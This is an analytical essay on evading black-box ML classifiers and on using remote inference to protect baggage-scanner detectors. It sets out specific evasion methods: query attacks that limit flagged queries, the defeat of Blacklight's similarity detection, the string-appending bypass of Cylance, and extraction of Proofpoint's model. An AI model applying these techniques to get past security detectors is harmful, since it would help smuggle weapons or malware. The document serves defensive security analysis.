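Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers have been counting the wrong thing. A security system reacts when it detects something forbidden, so the attacker pays much more for some answers than for others. They call a query "flagged" if the model puts it in the forbidden class, and write the cost of an attack as

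cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. On a social network, c_flagged might be the risk of losing an account. At a checkpoint, it is a search and possibly an arrest.

In the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, at least half of the queries were flagged. RayS, one of the most efficient, needed only 328 queries on a typical ImageNet photograph, but 244 of them were flagged. These attacks repeatedly search near the boundary between the two answers, where queries reveal the most, so their queries often land on the flagged side.

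The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. An attacker faces a similar problem when looking for the boundary between an image that passes and one that raises an alarm. Suppose there are 10,000 positions between them. A binary search, which halves the range each time, takes about 13 queries, and about half of them are flagged. Starting from the image that passes and moving one position at a time takes up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to move in steps of 100 until an image raises an alarm, then go back one step and continue one position at a time. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

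Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to modify RayS and tested both versions on a commercial detector of explicit images.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed if each allows seven violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The modified attack would need more queries in total but half as many accounts. The limit of seven comes from Meta's rules, under which a seventh violation brings a one-day restriction. The detector was harder to evade than the models in the team's other tests, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, whose brightness levels are too coarse for very fine adjustments. The changes to the images were noticeable.

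Attackers can also go too far in avoiding flagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that some of these stealthy attacks make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On the social network X, the 100 flagged queries might use up 10 accounts, while the million unflagged ones would require about 400 because of the daily posting limit. Their method lets the attacker choose how to weigh the two kinds of query. If a flagged query counts c times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the safe end instead of halfway. With c = 1 this is a binary search, and as c grows it approaches the one-position-at-a-time search. The method also moves the random samples for the gradient estimate further into the safe region, so that fewer are flagged. In some settings it improved on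 earlier attacks by up to 40%.

A query attack is still impractical for a passenger with a real weapon, because the modified RayS would lead to 79 bag searches and the first would probably end the attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues note that transfer attacks avoid this problem because they send the hidden model no queries before the final attempt, although they succeed less reliably.

### A buyer with a live connection

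If someone buys a scanner that can still log in to the server and sets it up in a warehouse, they can set off alarms without risking a search and keep adjusting an object until the alarms stop. This is the main exception to the protection that remote inference gives against query attacks.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reviewed 164 attacks and sorted them by what the attacker can do. They say that rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion may restrict an attacker. Their clearest example of an attacker without these restrictions is someone whose own hardware holds the model in a secure enclave. Anyone who buys a scanner containing a well-protected model is in this position for as long as the machine works. With remote inference, the server's operator can restrict the buyer, but has to notice that the machine has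 changed hands.

Customer vetting is meant to keep such buyers from getting access. The operator could open accounts only for airports, courthouses and other known sites, and cancel access whenever a machine is sold or retired. The operator should not rely on customers to report a sale, since TSA itself lost track of what was on a Secure 1000 it had given away. Regular checks that each scanner is still at its registered site would be safer. Vetting does little to stop a dishonest employee from using a properly registered machine at night.

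For vetting to work, the server also has to identify the machine sending each request. A manufacturer can put a secret key in a protected chip in each scanner and have the scanner sign its requests. The server then rejects requests without a valid signature, and the operator can cancel the key of a missing machine. A skilled owner might extract the key, as Chuang and colleagues did with server processors. But a stolen key is much less useful to an attacker than stolen weights, because it stops working once the operator cancels it.

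The defence also depends on what the scanner signs. If the key only proves the machine's identity, the buyer can send the server edited image files without scanning anything. At ten images a second, 2.8 million queries would take about three days. If the sensor signs each scan before the buyer can alter it, the buyer has to put a real object through the machine for every query. At one scan a minute, 10,000 queries would take about a week of continuous work.

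Honest customers send so many scans that a rate limit high enough for a busy lane would hardly slow down an attacker. Limiting alarms seems more promising, since query attacks cause so many of them, but ordinary bags cause alarms too. If a lane scans 2,000 bags a day and 5% of them cause false alarms, a limit set at that level would allow 100 alarms a day, more than the 79 flagged queries of the modified RayS attack. The operator could catch more attackers by comparing alarms with search results, because an airport can report what its officers found in each bag, while an attacker in a warehouse would have to invent the reports.

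The server can also withhold scores and return only an alarm. In 2018, this raised the number of queries that Ilyas and colleagues' attack needed from 11,650 to 2.8 million. It matters much less now that label-only attacks can succeed with a few dozen queries. Suya and colleagues found that their improved attack for services that return a few scores did worse than the best label-only attacks. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so researchers have probably neglected attacks that use a few scores, and withholding scores probably still has some value. It also makes the model harder to copy. But a checkpoint officer needs to know where in the bag to look, so the server would normally have to return a location as well as an alarm.

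### Detecting similar queries

A query attack sends the model many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Blacklight, which Li and colleagues developed at the University of Chicago, detects these attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear, and divides the image into many short overlapping segments. It converts each segment into a hash, a number that is always the same for the same contents but reveals nothing about them. Fifty of these hashes form the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query, Blacklight treats the new query as part of an attack.

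Li and colleagues tried five attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every one. It usually detected an attack after two to seven queries, although the slowest to detect took up to 48. When the server rejected the queries Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

An earlier system compared only queries from the same account and banned the account when it found an attack. Determined attackers still succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time. Li and colleagues assume that attackers control many accounts and can continue with another after a ban, so Blacklight compares each query with those of all customers.

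Three years later, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues defeated Blacklight and three similar defences by using their refusals as a source of information. The attacker first sends pairs of images that differ by varying amounts to find the smallest difference that the server accepts. The attacker then keeps queries at least that far apart and, if the server still refuses one, tries another. In the gradient estimate of Ilyas and colleagues, stronger noise provides this spacing. The table gives results for four attacks on an ImageNet classifier protected by Blacklight.

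| Attack | Answers it uses | Goal | Success before adapting | Success after adapting | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (Ilyas and colleagues' method) | Scores | A chosen wrong label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | A chosen wrong label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |

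At commercial services' prices, avoiding detection added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost of an attack. Feng and colleagues also tried a stricter version of Blacklight on a classifier of small images. The rate of false detections rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues got DPAttack past Blacklight simply by adding random noise to each query, which cut the detection rate from about 77% to zero. Within 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 41% to 43% of images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) describes another successful attack on Blacklight and warns that such systems may mistake a series of harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, for an attack. The same mistake might occur when an officer rescans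 a bag after removing a laptop. None of these teams tested X-ray scans, so the rate of false detections at a checkpoint is unknown.

Feng and colleagues discuss returning random answers to suspicious-looking queries to confuse the attacker. They point out that an attacker could then get a wrong answer without even altering the image. At a checkpoint this defence would be dangerous, because a random "no alarm" could let a weapon through.

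One advantage of a scanner network over a public cloud service is that accounts are hard to get. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts to defeat the earlier account-banning system. Anyone can open that many on a public service, but with device authentication each account would require another scanner with a working key. That would stop most of the attacks they tested, though two of them needed only two or three accounts.

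The operator can also respond without the attacker seeing it. Feng and colleagues' method depends on refusals or bans to work out what the defence detects. A scanner's server could answer suspicious queries as usual while alerting a person, who could phone the site and ask what the staff were scanning. This is realistic with a few thousand machines, though it would not be for a public service with anonymous customers. An attack that needs only 20 queries might finish before anyone made the call. But the server would still have a record of the scans, including the one that evaded the model, and the operator could use them to retrain the model before the attacker reached an airport.

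## An antivirus program on customers' machines and a mail filter on a server

In 2019, researchers evaded two commercial products, one designed to stop malicious software and the other fraudulent mail. Cylance installed its antivirus model on every customer's computer. Proofpoint kept its mail filter's model on mail servers, where the researchers couldn't access it, but they managed to collect the scores it gave to messages. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists both cases as exercises by researchers, not as crimes.

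### Cylance's antivirus program

Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to decide whether a Windows program was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how Skylight Cyber, a small Australian security firm, reverse-engineered the product. The team chose it because anyone could get a copy and because Cylance was known as a leader in the field.

They first turned on detailed logging, which made the product record the score it gave each file. Scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the safest. A slightly altered version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852.

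The product contained both the encrypted model and the key to decrypt it. At first the team did not need the key, because they wrote a small program that called Cylance's own scoring code. The program gave the hacking tool a score of −0.852764, which matched the log. With it, they could score any file in private, as often as they liked.

The scoring code measures a file's properties, such as its date stamp and the number of sections it has, and turns them into a list of 7,000 numbers. Three tables of weights then reduce this list to 256 numbers, to another 256, and finally to one:

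score = f₃(C · f₂(B · f₁(A · x))),

where x is the list of 7,000 numbers, A, B and C are the tables of weights, and each f is a simple curve that keeps the network from being linear. That comes to about 1.9 million weights. A separate step compares the file with a short list of known programs and can overrule the score if the match is close. Skylight's guess was that Cylance had added this step in a hurry to correct mistakes in the main model.

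The team considered making a malicious file resemble one of the trusted programs on the list, but the file would have had to match thousands of properties, some of them very hard to change. So they looked for properties that were easy to change and had a large effect on the score. Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on text inside the file, and adding text does not alter what a program does. The model stored this text only as hashes, so the team could not tell which pieces would help. But one of the trusted programs was a popular online game, and they suspected that Cylance had also trained the main model to accept it. When they added text from the game to the hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999.

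Skylight reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a larger test, 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as harmless. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the method succeeded only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, but does not explain the difference. The difference matters less than it seems to, because an attacker with a copy of the product can test each file before using it and discard the ones that fail.

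Skylight made its method public on 18 July 2019. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that the firm had not told Cylance first. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass", according to SC Media, and sent customers an automatic patch three days later. The patch added checks for tampering to the code that reads files, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

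Cylance said this fully solved the problem. On 7 September, however, Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch would stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but it expected the remaining features to still give attackers many options. It also thought Skylight's way of finding exploitable features would probably work on other companies' products.

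If Cylance had kept the model on a server, Skylight's team could not have scored files in private, read the list of trusted programs or checked which text the model used. They might still have guessed that adding text from a popular program would help malware avoid detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* calls this method a rediscovery of a "good word" attack that researchers had described for spam filters in 2005. A customer could have tested the idea by submitting a few altered files and seeing which ones the product blocked. But Cylance would have received those files and might have learned of the attack before Skylight published it.

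### A hidden model with known features

Some antivirus companies run a program on the customer's computer that measures a file's features and sends them to a server, where a model uses them to classify the file. MITRE describes a 2021 exercise in which Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's models with this setup. They did not use the model's weights, but they knew which features it received, and most of the malicious files they modified evaded detection.

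A scanner manufacturer might also want to compute features on the scanner and send only those to the server, because CT scans are large and a short list of features would be quicker to send. The scanner's owner could then study the software that computes the features and learn which properties of a bag the hidden model uses. Sending the whole scan would take more bandwidth but would keep that software on the server.

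### Proofpoint's scores

Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores in each email's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide, so that customers could use the scores in other software. Senders do not usually see the header of a message after it arrives. But if someone wrote to an address that did not exist, and the customer had not set the filter to reject such mail, the filter scored the message and passed it to the customer's mail server. That server returned the message as undeliverable, with the scores still in the header.

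Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security used scores from these headers to train a copy of the model. They presented the work, known as Proof Pudding, at the hacking conference DerbyCon in September 2019, in a talk listed as *42* (DerbyCon, 2019). They released their code and the scored data in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019).

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces MITRE's account of the attack. The message header contained several scores, and the researchers chose one that was closely related to the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring their order. Then they searched the network for words that strongly influenced its predictions. "Asset" and "calculation" were associated with high scores, and "software" and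 "unsub" with low ones. They used these findings to write malicious messages that got better scores from the real filter.

MITRE says that these messages bypassed the filter, but its summary doesn't give a success rate or the number of scored messages used to build the copy. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the attack achieved. It says the researchers copied an intermediate score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine that produced this score dealt only with spam, while other parts of the product looked for malicious software. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a second, newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. The company rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

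If Proofpoint is right about the score, the experiment shows that the copy had learned something true about the hidden model, but it doesn't show how many malicious messages would have reached an inbox. Proofpoint gave no test results for its other layers, though, and it referred only to "the vast majority" of customers, since some relied on the older engine alone.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reaches their own servers. They could also remove the scores from the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

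NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) gives the flaw's official number as CVE-2019-20634. One heading on Proofpoint's page has two of the digits swapped, and some later references repeat the error.

### What a score reveals

Pearce and Landers built a copy of a model from its answers. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) explains that a copy trained on scores can match the hidden model more closely than one trained on labels, because each score carries more information. For example, an attacker could work out every weight of the linear detector from exact scores, but if the detector only shows whether it raised an alarm, changing one pixel rarely changes the result.

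Information theory puts an upper limit on what each answer can reveal. One of 999 possible scores carries at most log₂ 999, or about 10 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. It carries less if one answer is much more common than the other. For a scanner that raises an alarm for 5% of ordinary bags, the average is

−0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

To get a full bit of information from each scan, an attacker would have to send bags with an even chance of setting off the alarm. At a real checkpoint, officers would then search about half of those bags.

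### Why a rough copy can be enough

An attacker can make do with a copy that only partly agrees with the hidden model. Against the linear detector, a copy with only 60% of the signs right still lowered the score. An attacker trying to get past a mail filter can also choose which words to add, so the copy only has to be mostly right about those words. A message also has room for dozens of extra words, which helps the attacker, although a person reading it might find it odd.

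Copies trained only on a target's labels can be too rough to be useful. SpecterOps tested this with three models that detect obfuscated PowerShell scripts, which are Windows scripts rewritten to hide what they do. The targets were a linear model, a model built from decision trees and a neural network. SpecterOps collected 1,500 scripts, made an obfuscated version of each, and had each target label all 3,000. It then trained six kinds of copy for each target on 80% of the labelled scripts.

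Attacks designed on the most promising copies mostly failed against the targets. The author changed each script many times until the copy gave it a very low score, but the target still classified it as obfuscated. The copy that agreed best with a target's labels was also not necessarily the best one for designing attacks. For the linear target, one type of decision-tree model matched the labels most closely, but attacks designed on another type transferred at the highest rate.

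After asking Will Pearce for advice, the author made changes that included training the copies on probabilities instead of labels. A probability of 0.73 shows roughly how far a script is from the boundary, which a label does not. This was one practitioner's experiment on small models, so it does not show that copies trained on labels always fail. It also tested only attacks that use a copy. DPAttack, which fooled cloud image classifiers with about 20 queries, needed only labels and no copy.

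The author faced another difficulty because the attack algorithms returned lists of altered feature values, and there was no obvious way to turn such a list back into a script that still ran and did its job. Liu and colleagues had to solve the equivalent problem for X-rays before they could print X-Adv's metal objects.

An answer can also reveal a lot about a hidden model without including a score. A translated sentence, for example, contains many words, and each gives information about the model. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied hosted translation services by collecting their translations. MITRE reports that the copy came close to the quality of the commercial systems. The researchers used it to design sentences that made Google Translate and Systran change particular words, produce vulgar output or drop whole sentences.

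### What a scanner's server should return

A scanner's server usually has to return a location as well as an alarm, but its operator can choose how precise the answer is. The table assumes that the server reports at most one object per scan.

| Answer from the server | Most information per scan |
|---|---|
| Alarm or no alarm | 1 bit |
| No alarm, or an alarm in one of eight parts of the bag | About 3 bits |
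| A score from 1 to 999 | About 10 bits |
| A score and a box, with each edge at one of 16 positions | About 24 bits |

These are upper limits, and some bits are more useful to an attacker than others. Much of the information in a box is the object's position, which the attacker already knows. The score is more useful to an attacker than the box, but less useful to the officer, who has to open the bag whether the score is 620 or 940. A checkpoint would therefore lose very little by leaving the score out.

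Removing the score from the officer's screen is not enough, because it could still leak through a maintenance screen, a log sent to a contractor or a file passed to the workstation. Skylight found Cylance's scores in a log, and Pearce and Landers found Proofpoint's in email headers. Both companies had provided the scores to help customers manage their systems, and Proofpoint's leaked through its customers' mail servers. It is safest never to let the scores leave the server.

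Archives need the same care. An airport might store its scans with the detector's results to investigate complaints or train officers. Anyone who copied that archive would have a large set of real scans labelled by the hidden model, and could use it to train a substitute without querying the server. Rate limits and customer vetting would not prevent this, because they only restrict access to the server.

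### From files and mail to bags

Skylight could read Cylance's list of trusted programs and test finished files in private until they passed. Pearce and Landers had to work from a copy of one score, and they could not find out in advance what the rest of Proofpoint's system would do with a message. The two cases cannot show how much safer a hidden model is than an installed one, because the products did different jobs, different people attacked them, and only the Cylance attack has published success rates.

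The trick that defeated Cylance would probably work less well on a scanner. Cylance's model gave each file a single score, so harmless text anywhere in the file could outweigh signs of malicious code. An object detector scores many regions of an image separately, so a harmless laptop at one end of a suitcase should have little effect on the score for a knife at the other end. X-Adv shows that other objects can still interfere, but its metal objects needed carefully computed shapes and positions. They also lost much of their effect when they moved, a problem that an attacker adding text to a file doesn't have.

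The bias that Skylight suspected may carry over to security scanners. A scanner's manufacturer is under pressure to reduce false alarms, and if one popular product keeps causing them, engineers may retrain the detector to accept it. The detector could then become too lenient whenever that product, or something shaped like it, lies next to a prohibited item. The manufacturer can test for this by scanning the product together with weapons before releasing the new version. Remote inference would keep an attacker from finding the bias by examining the model, but the attacker could still guess it.

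A server also makes corrections easier to deliver. Cylance's patch reached only the machines that connected to its update service, and the home edition was still vulnerable seven weeks after Skylight's post. A company that runs one model on its own server can replace it for every customer at once. But a scanner manufacturer could not change its detector every five minutes, the way Proofpoint changes its spam rules. Security authorities certify detection software before airports may use it, and a hurried change might make the detector miss something it used to catch. Until the authorities approved a corrected model, attacks designed on a copy of the old model would keep working at every checkpoint still using the old model.

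## Remote screening of checked bags between Incheon and the United States

Some airports already send baggage scans to another country for a decision. Since August 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has reviewed scans from Incheon International Airport, near Seoul, while the bags are in flight to the United States. CBP calls the system International Remote Baggage Screening. The agencies and companies involved present it as a way to shorten connections, not to protect a model's weights. But a scanner that used remote inference would face many of the same practical problems, with far less time to get an answer.

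### Clearing a bag in mid-flight

Travellers from Seoul who changed planes in Los Angeles or Seattle used to collect their bags, take them through customs and check them in again. According to the Korea Times' *No more baggage claim* (2026), the whole process, including immigration, typically took 90 minutes. Under the new system, a bag that CBP has cleared goes straight to the connecting flight. The Korean transport ministry expects this to save at least 20 minutes. A CBP official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cloud Modernization Fuels AI, Screening Capabilities at CBP* estimated a saving of 25 to 40 minutes per passenger as the programme grows.

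CBP uses the scan that Incheon already makes for aviation security. Smiths Detection, a British manufacturer, supplied the airport's Terminal 2 with CT scanners (the HI-SCAN 10080 XCT) and 22 licences for the software that exports their images. The files use version 3.0 of DICOS, the format that TSA has chosen for its own networked scanners. According to Delta Air Lines' *Seoul Incheon (ICN) Checked Baggage X-Ray Images*, the airline sends CBP the images and bag-tag data over a dedicated secure network when the flight departs. If CBP wants to inspect a bag after landing, officers tell the passenger.

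The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) helped connect these organisations' systems through cloud computing. It had already worked on a pilot called Common Viewer Air, which used Amazon's cloud to carry CT scans from foreign airports to a US command centre (PNNL, *Non-Intrusive Inspection and Detection for Border Security*, 2021). PNNL also led the group that wrote an open data format for the pilot, so that CBP could use the best available detection algorithms and not only the scanner manufacturer's. According to PNNL (2026), its staff helped the governments and security organisations reach agreements that respected each partner's privacy laws.

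The service from Incheon began with three flights to Atlanta. The Asia Business Daily's *Transfers at Incheon-Atlanta Airports Become Easier with Korean Air-Delta Air Lines Partnership* lists them as Korean Air's KE035 and Delta's DL188 and DL026. The service has since expanded to four more US airports.

| US airport | In service from | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | August 2025 | Korean Air and Delta |
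| Detroit | April 2026 | Delta |
| Minneapolis | April 2026 | Delta |
| Los Angeles | June 2026 | Korean Air |
| Seattle | June 2026 | Korean Air and Delta |

The Los Angeles and Seattle routes carried 421,000 passengers in 2025, and 127,000 of them changed planes on arrival, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Baggage-Free Transfers' Introduced at Los Angeles and Seattle Airports*. CBP also reviews bags from other countries. The programme began in April 2025 on American Airlines' flights from Sydney to Los Angeles, according to The National Law Review. Delta Air Lines' *Delta gives customers back time with Seamless Baggage Transfer* (2026) also lists routes to Atlanta from London Heathrow and Tokyo Haneda.

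### What people decide and what software decides

Incheon airport decides whether a bag may fly. CBP receives the images only when the flight departs, so its review cannot keep a bomb out of the hold. Delta's notice describes the review as customs screening, which looks for items that people may not bring into the country. A mistake in this review could let drugs or an illegal weapon through, but it would not endanger the flight from Seoul. CBP can take hours because the airport has already cleared the bag to fly.

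It is less clear how many of the images a CBP officer sees. PNNL's *International Remote Baggage Screening* describes CBP and TSA officers reviewing CT images before the passengers arrive. *How Customs and Border Protection uses cloud-based technologies to protect the nation*, an Amazon Web Services report on a 2025 panel with two CBP technology leaders, describes CBP software that sends anomalous images to officers, including staff at the National Targeting Center, who decide what to do. If officers see only those images, the process is the customs equivalent of TSA's "image on alarm only" lane, and a bag in which the software finds nothing unusual gets through customs without anyone at CBP looking at it.

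CBP runs its anomaly detectors in its own cloud systems, so someone who bought one of Incheon's scanners would not find them inside. To that extent, the system already works like remote inference. CBP apparently wants to keep this arrangement, since MeriTalk reports that the agency has asked companies for image-analysis algorithms that highlight suspicious areas, assign risk scores, and can run inside systems CBP owns. The scanner's explosives detector lacks this protection if it runs on the machine, as these detectors normally do.

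### Throughput and delay

Throughput is the number of bags a line can process in an hour, and delay is how long each bag waits for its screening result. A long delay doesn't have to reduce throughput if the bags have somewhere to wait. On the Incheon routes they wait in the aircraft, and even the shortest flight, to Seattle, takes about ten hours.

A baggage belt allows much less time. Smiths Detection's *HI-SCAN 10080 XCT* gives a belt speed of 0.5 metres per second and a throughput of up to 1,800 bags an hour, or one every two seconds. Smiths Detection's *SDX 10080 SCT*, the datasheet for the scanner's successor, bases such a figure on bags that are 80 cm long on average, with gaps of under 20 cm, so each bag takes up about a metre of belt.

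If bags arrive at a rate r and each waits for a time D, the number waiting is

N = r · D,

and on a belt that moves at speed v they need a length of

L = v · D.

The table applies these formulas to a full line, with r at 0.5 bags per second and v at 0.5 metres per second.

| Delay | Bags waiting | Belt needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 or 2 | 1.5 m |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 5 m |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 15 m |
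| 10 hours | 18,000 | 18 km |

An airport could probably find room for five or even fifteen metres of extra belt. It already needs somewhere to hold a bag while a screener reviews an alarm.

Staffing limits screening more than belt capacity does. If an officer needs 30 seconds per image, one officer can review 300 bags from a single flight in two and a half hours. Reviewing every bag on a full line as it arrives would take 15 officers working without a break. An airport that wants a result for every bag within seconds therefore has to let software clear most of them.

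### The size of a scan

The delay depends partly on how much data the scanner has to send. A CT image consists of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and its uncompressed size is

size = (volume scanned ÷ volume of one voxel) × bytes per voxel.

The estimates below assume two bytes per voxel. The suitcase measures 80 by 50 by 30 cm. The full image also includes the empty space around it, up to the scanner's maximum of 100 by 80 cm.

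| What the scanner sends | Voxel edge | Size | Bandwidth for one bag every two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase only | 2 mm | 30 MB | 0.12 Gbit/s |
| Suitcase only | 1 mm | 240 MB | 0.96 Gbit/s |
| Full image | 2 mm | 160 MB | 0.64 Gbit/s |
| Full image | 1 mm | 1,280 MB | 5.12 Gbit/s |

A scanner that sends a separate image for each of two X-ray energies would transmit twice as much data as one that sends a single image. Compression would reduce the amount of data, but only lossless compression preserves every value. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, could remove faint traces of a real threat. An authority would have to test the detector with the compression switched on.

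Incheon's system can work with a much slower connection. If a flight carries 300 bags and each scan takes up 240 MB, sending all 72 GB within the first hour of the flight takes 0.16 Gbit/s, a sixth of what one full line would need for scans of the same size. CBP still sets criteria for transmission rates, image suitability and the protection of personal data, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Incheon begins remote baggage screening*.

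### How long the answer takes

Distance adds little to the delay. Atlanta is about 11,500 km from Seoul, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip takes at least 0.12 seconds. Cables do not follow the shortest path, but even twice that time would require only 12 cm more belt. The round trip to a server 500 km away could take as little as 0.005 seconds.

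Connection speed has a larger effect. A 240 MB scan takes 1.9 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s and 0.2 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. If the model then needs one second, a server in Atlanta could answer about 3 seconds after the scan at 1 Gbit/s and about 1.3 seconds after it at 10 Gbit/s.

The slower connection would also be busy 96% of the time, which leaves almost no room for irregular traffic. Suppose that several quieter lanes share it and their scans arrive at random moments, but at the same average rate of one every two seconds. Queueing theory gives the average wait before a scan can even start to upload as

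W = ρ · s / (2 · (1 − ρ)),

where s is the time needed to send one scan and ρ is the share of time that the connection is busy. At 1 Gbit/s, s is 1.92 seconds and ρ is 0.96, so the average wait is 23 seconds. At 10 Gbit/s it is a hundredth of a second.

If scans are produced faster than the connection can send them, the delay keeps growing. At 0.1 Gbit/s, even a 30 MB scan takes 2.4 seconds to send, while a new one arrives every two seconds. After an hour at full speed, 300 scans would be waiting, and the last would reach the server 12 minutes late.

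An airport also has to plan for unusually slow answers. If the belt has room for ten seconds of waiting and one answer in a thousand takes longer, about two bags an hour will reach the end of the belt without an answer. The safe choice is to send them to an inspection room, like bags that the X-rays fail to penetrate. Staff could easily handle two extra bags an hour, but a bad connection could leave them with hundreds.

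### Frankfurt and Maastricht

Two European airports put new detection models into service in 2026. Passenger Terminal Today reported in January that Fraport, which operates Frankfurt Airport, was using automatic prohibited-item detection on more than 50 Smiths Detection CT scanners across all terminals. The software marks forbidden objects in carry-on bags, and checkpoint staff make the final decision.

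Passenger Terminal Today also reported that Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using a Smiths Detection system for hold baggage on 1 July. The system processes more than 1,800 bags an hour, and the airport calls it the first AI-driven system of its kind in operation anywhere. Its detection layer, ICMore, adds to the scanner's capabilities without changing the hardware, and the manufacturer can continue to train it.

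Neither article identifies the computers that run the models. The unchanged hardware at Maastricht suggests that the new layer could run on the scanner's existing computer, but it could also run on a server at the airport. Nothing indicates that either airport sends scans to a server outside its control, so the two cases are not evidence that remote inference works at this speed. If each of Frankfurt's scanners holds the model, Fraport must guard more than 50 copies and wipe them when it replaces the machines.

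Remote inference would be easier to fit into Frankfurt's checkpoints than into a hold-baggage line, because the officer's screen could show the image immediately and add the model's marks a second or two later. The bandwidth would also be manageable. A scan of a 60 by 40 by 30 cm tray at 1 mm resolution would be 144 MB. If each of 50 scanners sent one every 15 seconds, the airport would need about 3.8 Gbit/s in total.

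### Whose law covers the images

A scan from Incheon falls under Korean law when the airport makes it and under US law once CBP has it. Smiths Detection states that the data handling meets the requirements of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and CBP's security rules. According to Delta's notice, the transfer takes place under a "Mobility Regulatory Sandbox" exemption for demonstrations. When the National Assembly passed the act that created this sandbox, the law firm Shin & Kim (2023) explained that it supports trials where existing rules lack suitable standards or do not fit. Both companies' statements can be true, since the exemption may be what makes the transfer lawful. But Delta does not name the rule that made an exemption necessary, and an exemption for a demonstration seems a weak basis for a permanent service.

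U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has a strong claim to see the images, because US customs regulations already let its officers search any baggage that arrives from abroad. CBP's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2009) requires it to delete inspection images, including those of personal luggage, within 30 days unless law enforcement needs them.

A company that ran a detection model for airports would have no right of its own to search the bags. Its access would depend on its contract with the airport and on the privacy law of each country involved. Keeping the server in the same country as the scanner would avoid transferring data between two legal systems. The choice of location has little effect on delay, since even a server across the Pacific adds only a fraction of a second.

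The company could also work with less information than CBP. Customs officers need to know whose bag it is, so the airline sends bag-tag data with the image. A detection model needs only the image and a random number, which the airport can match to the bag when the result comes back. The image may still reveal something private, such as a medical device, but the server's operator would not know whose it was. Running the model inside the scanner would avoid the transfer, though the privacy argument for doing so is weaker for baggage than for photos on a phone.

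A short retention limit would make attacks harder to investigate, because the server's operator needs old scans to recognise query attacks and retrain the model. A lane that scans 2,000 bags a day would produce 60,000 scans in 30 days, or about 14 terabytes at 240 MB each. The operator could delete the scans on schedule and keep only fingerprints like Blacklight's, but it couldn't retrain the model on those, so it would need permission to keep suspicious scans for longer.

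### Changing a certified model

Authorities certify a detector by testing a particular version of it. Smiths Detection lists approvals for the 10080 XCT from TSA, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), the UK's Department for Transport and the French technical service STAC. At Frankfurt, Germany's interior ministry set the certification requirements for the new software. A company that served customers in all these jurisdictions from one server would have to keep running the old model for countries that had not yet approved the new one, whereas a mail-filter company can replace its model for everyone at once.

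ECAC has certified the hardware and algorithms of Maastricht's system, but the added layer can keep learning to recognise new materials and methods of concealment. The airport's announcement does not say how much the layer may change before it needs retesting. Retesting matters because training that improves a model's average score can still make it worse at finding a particular item.

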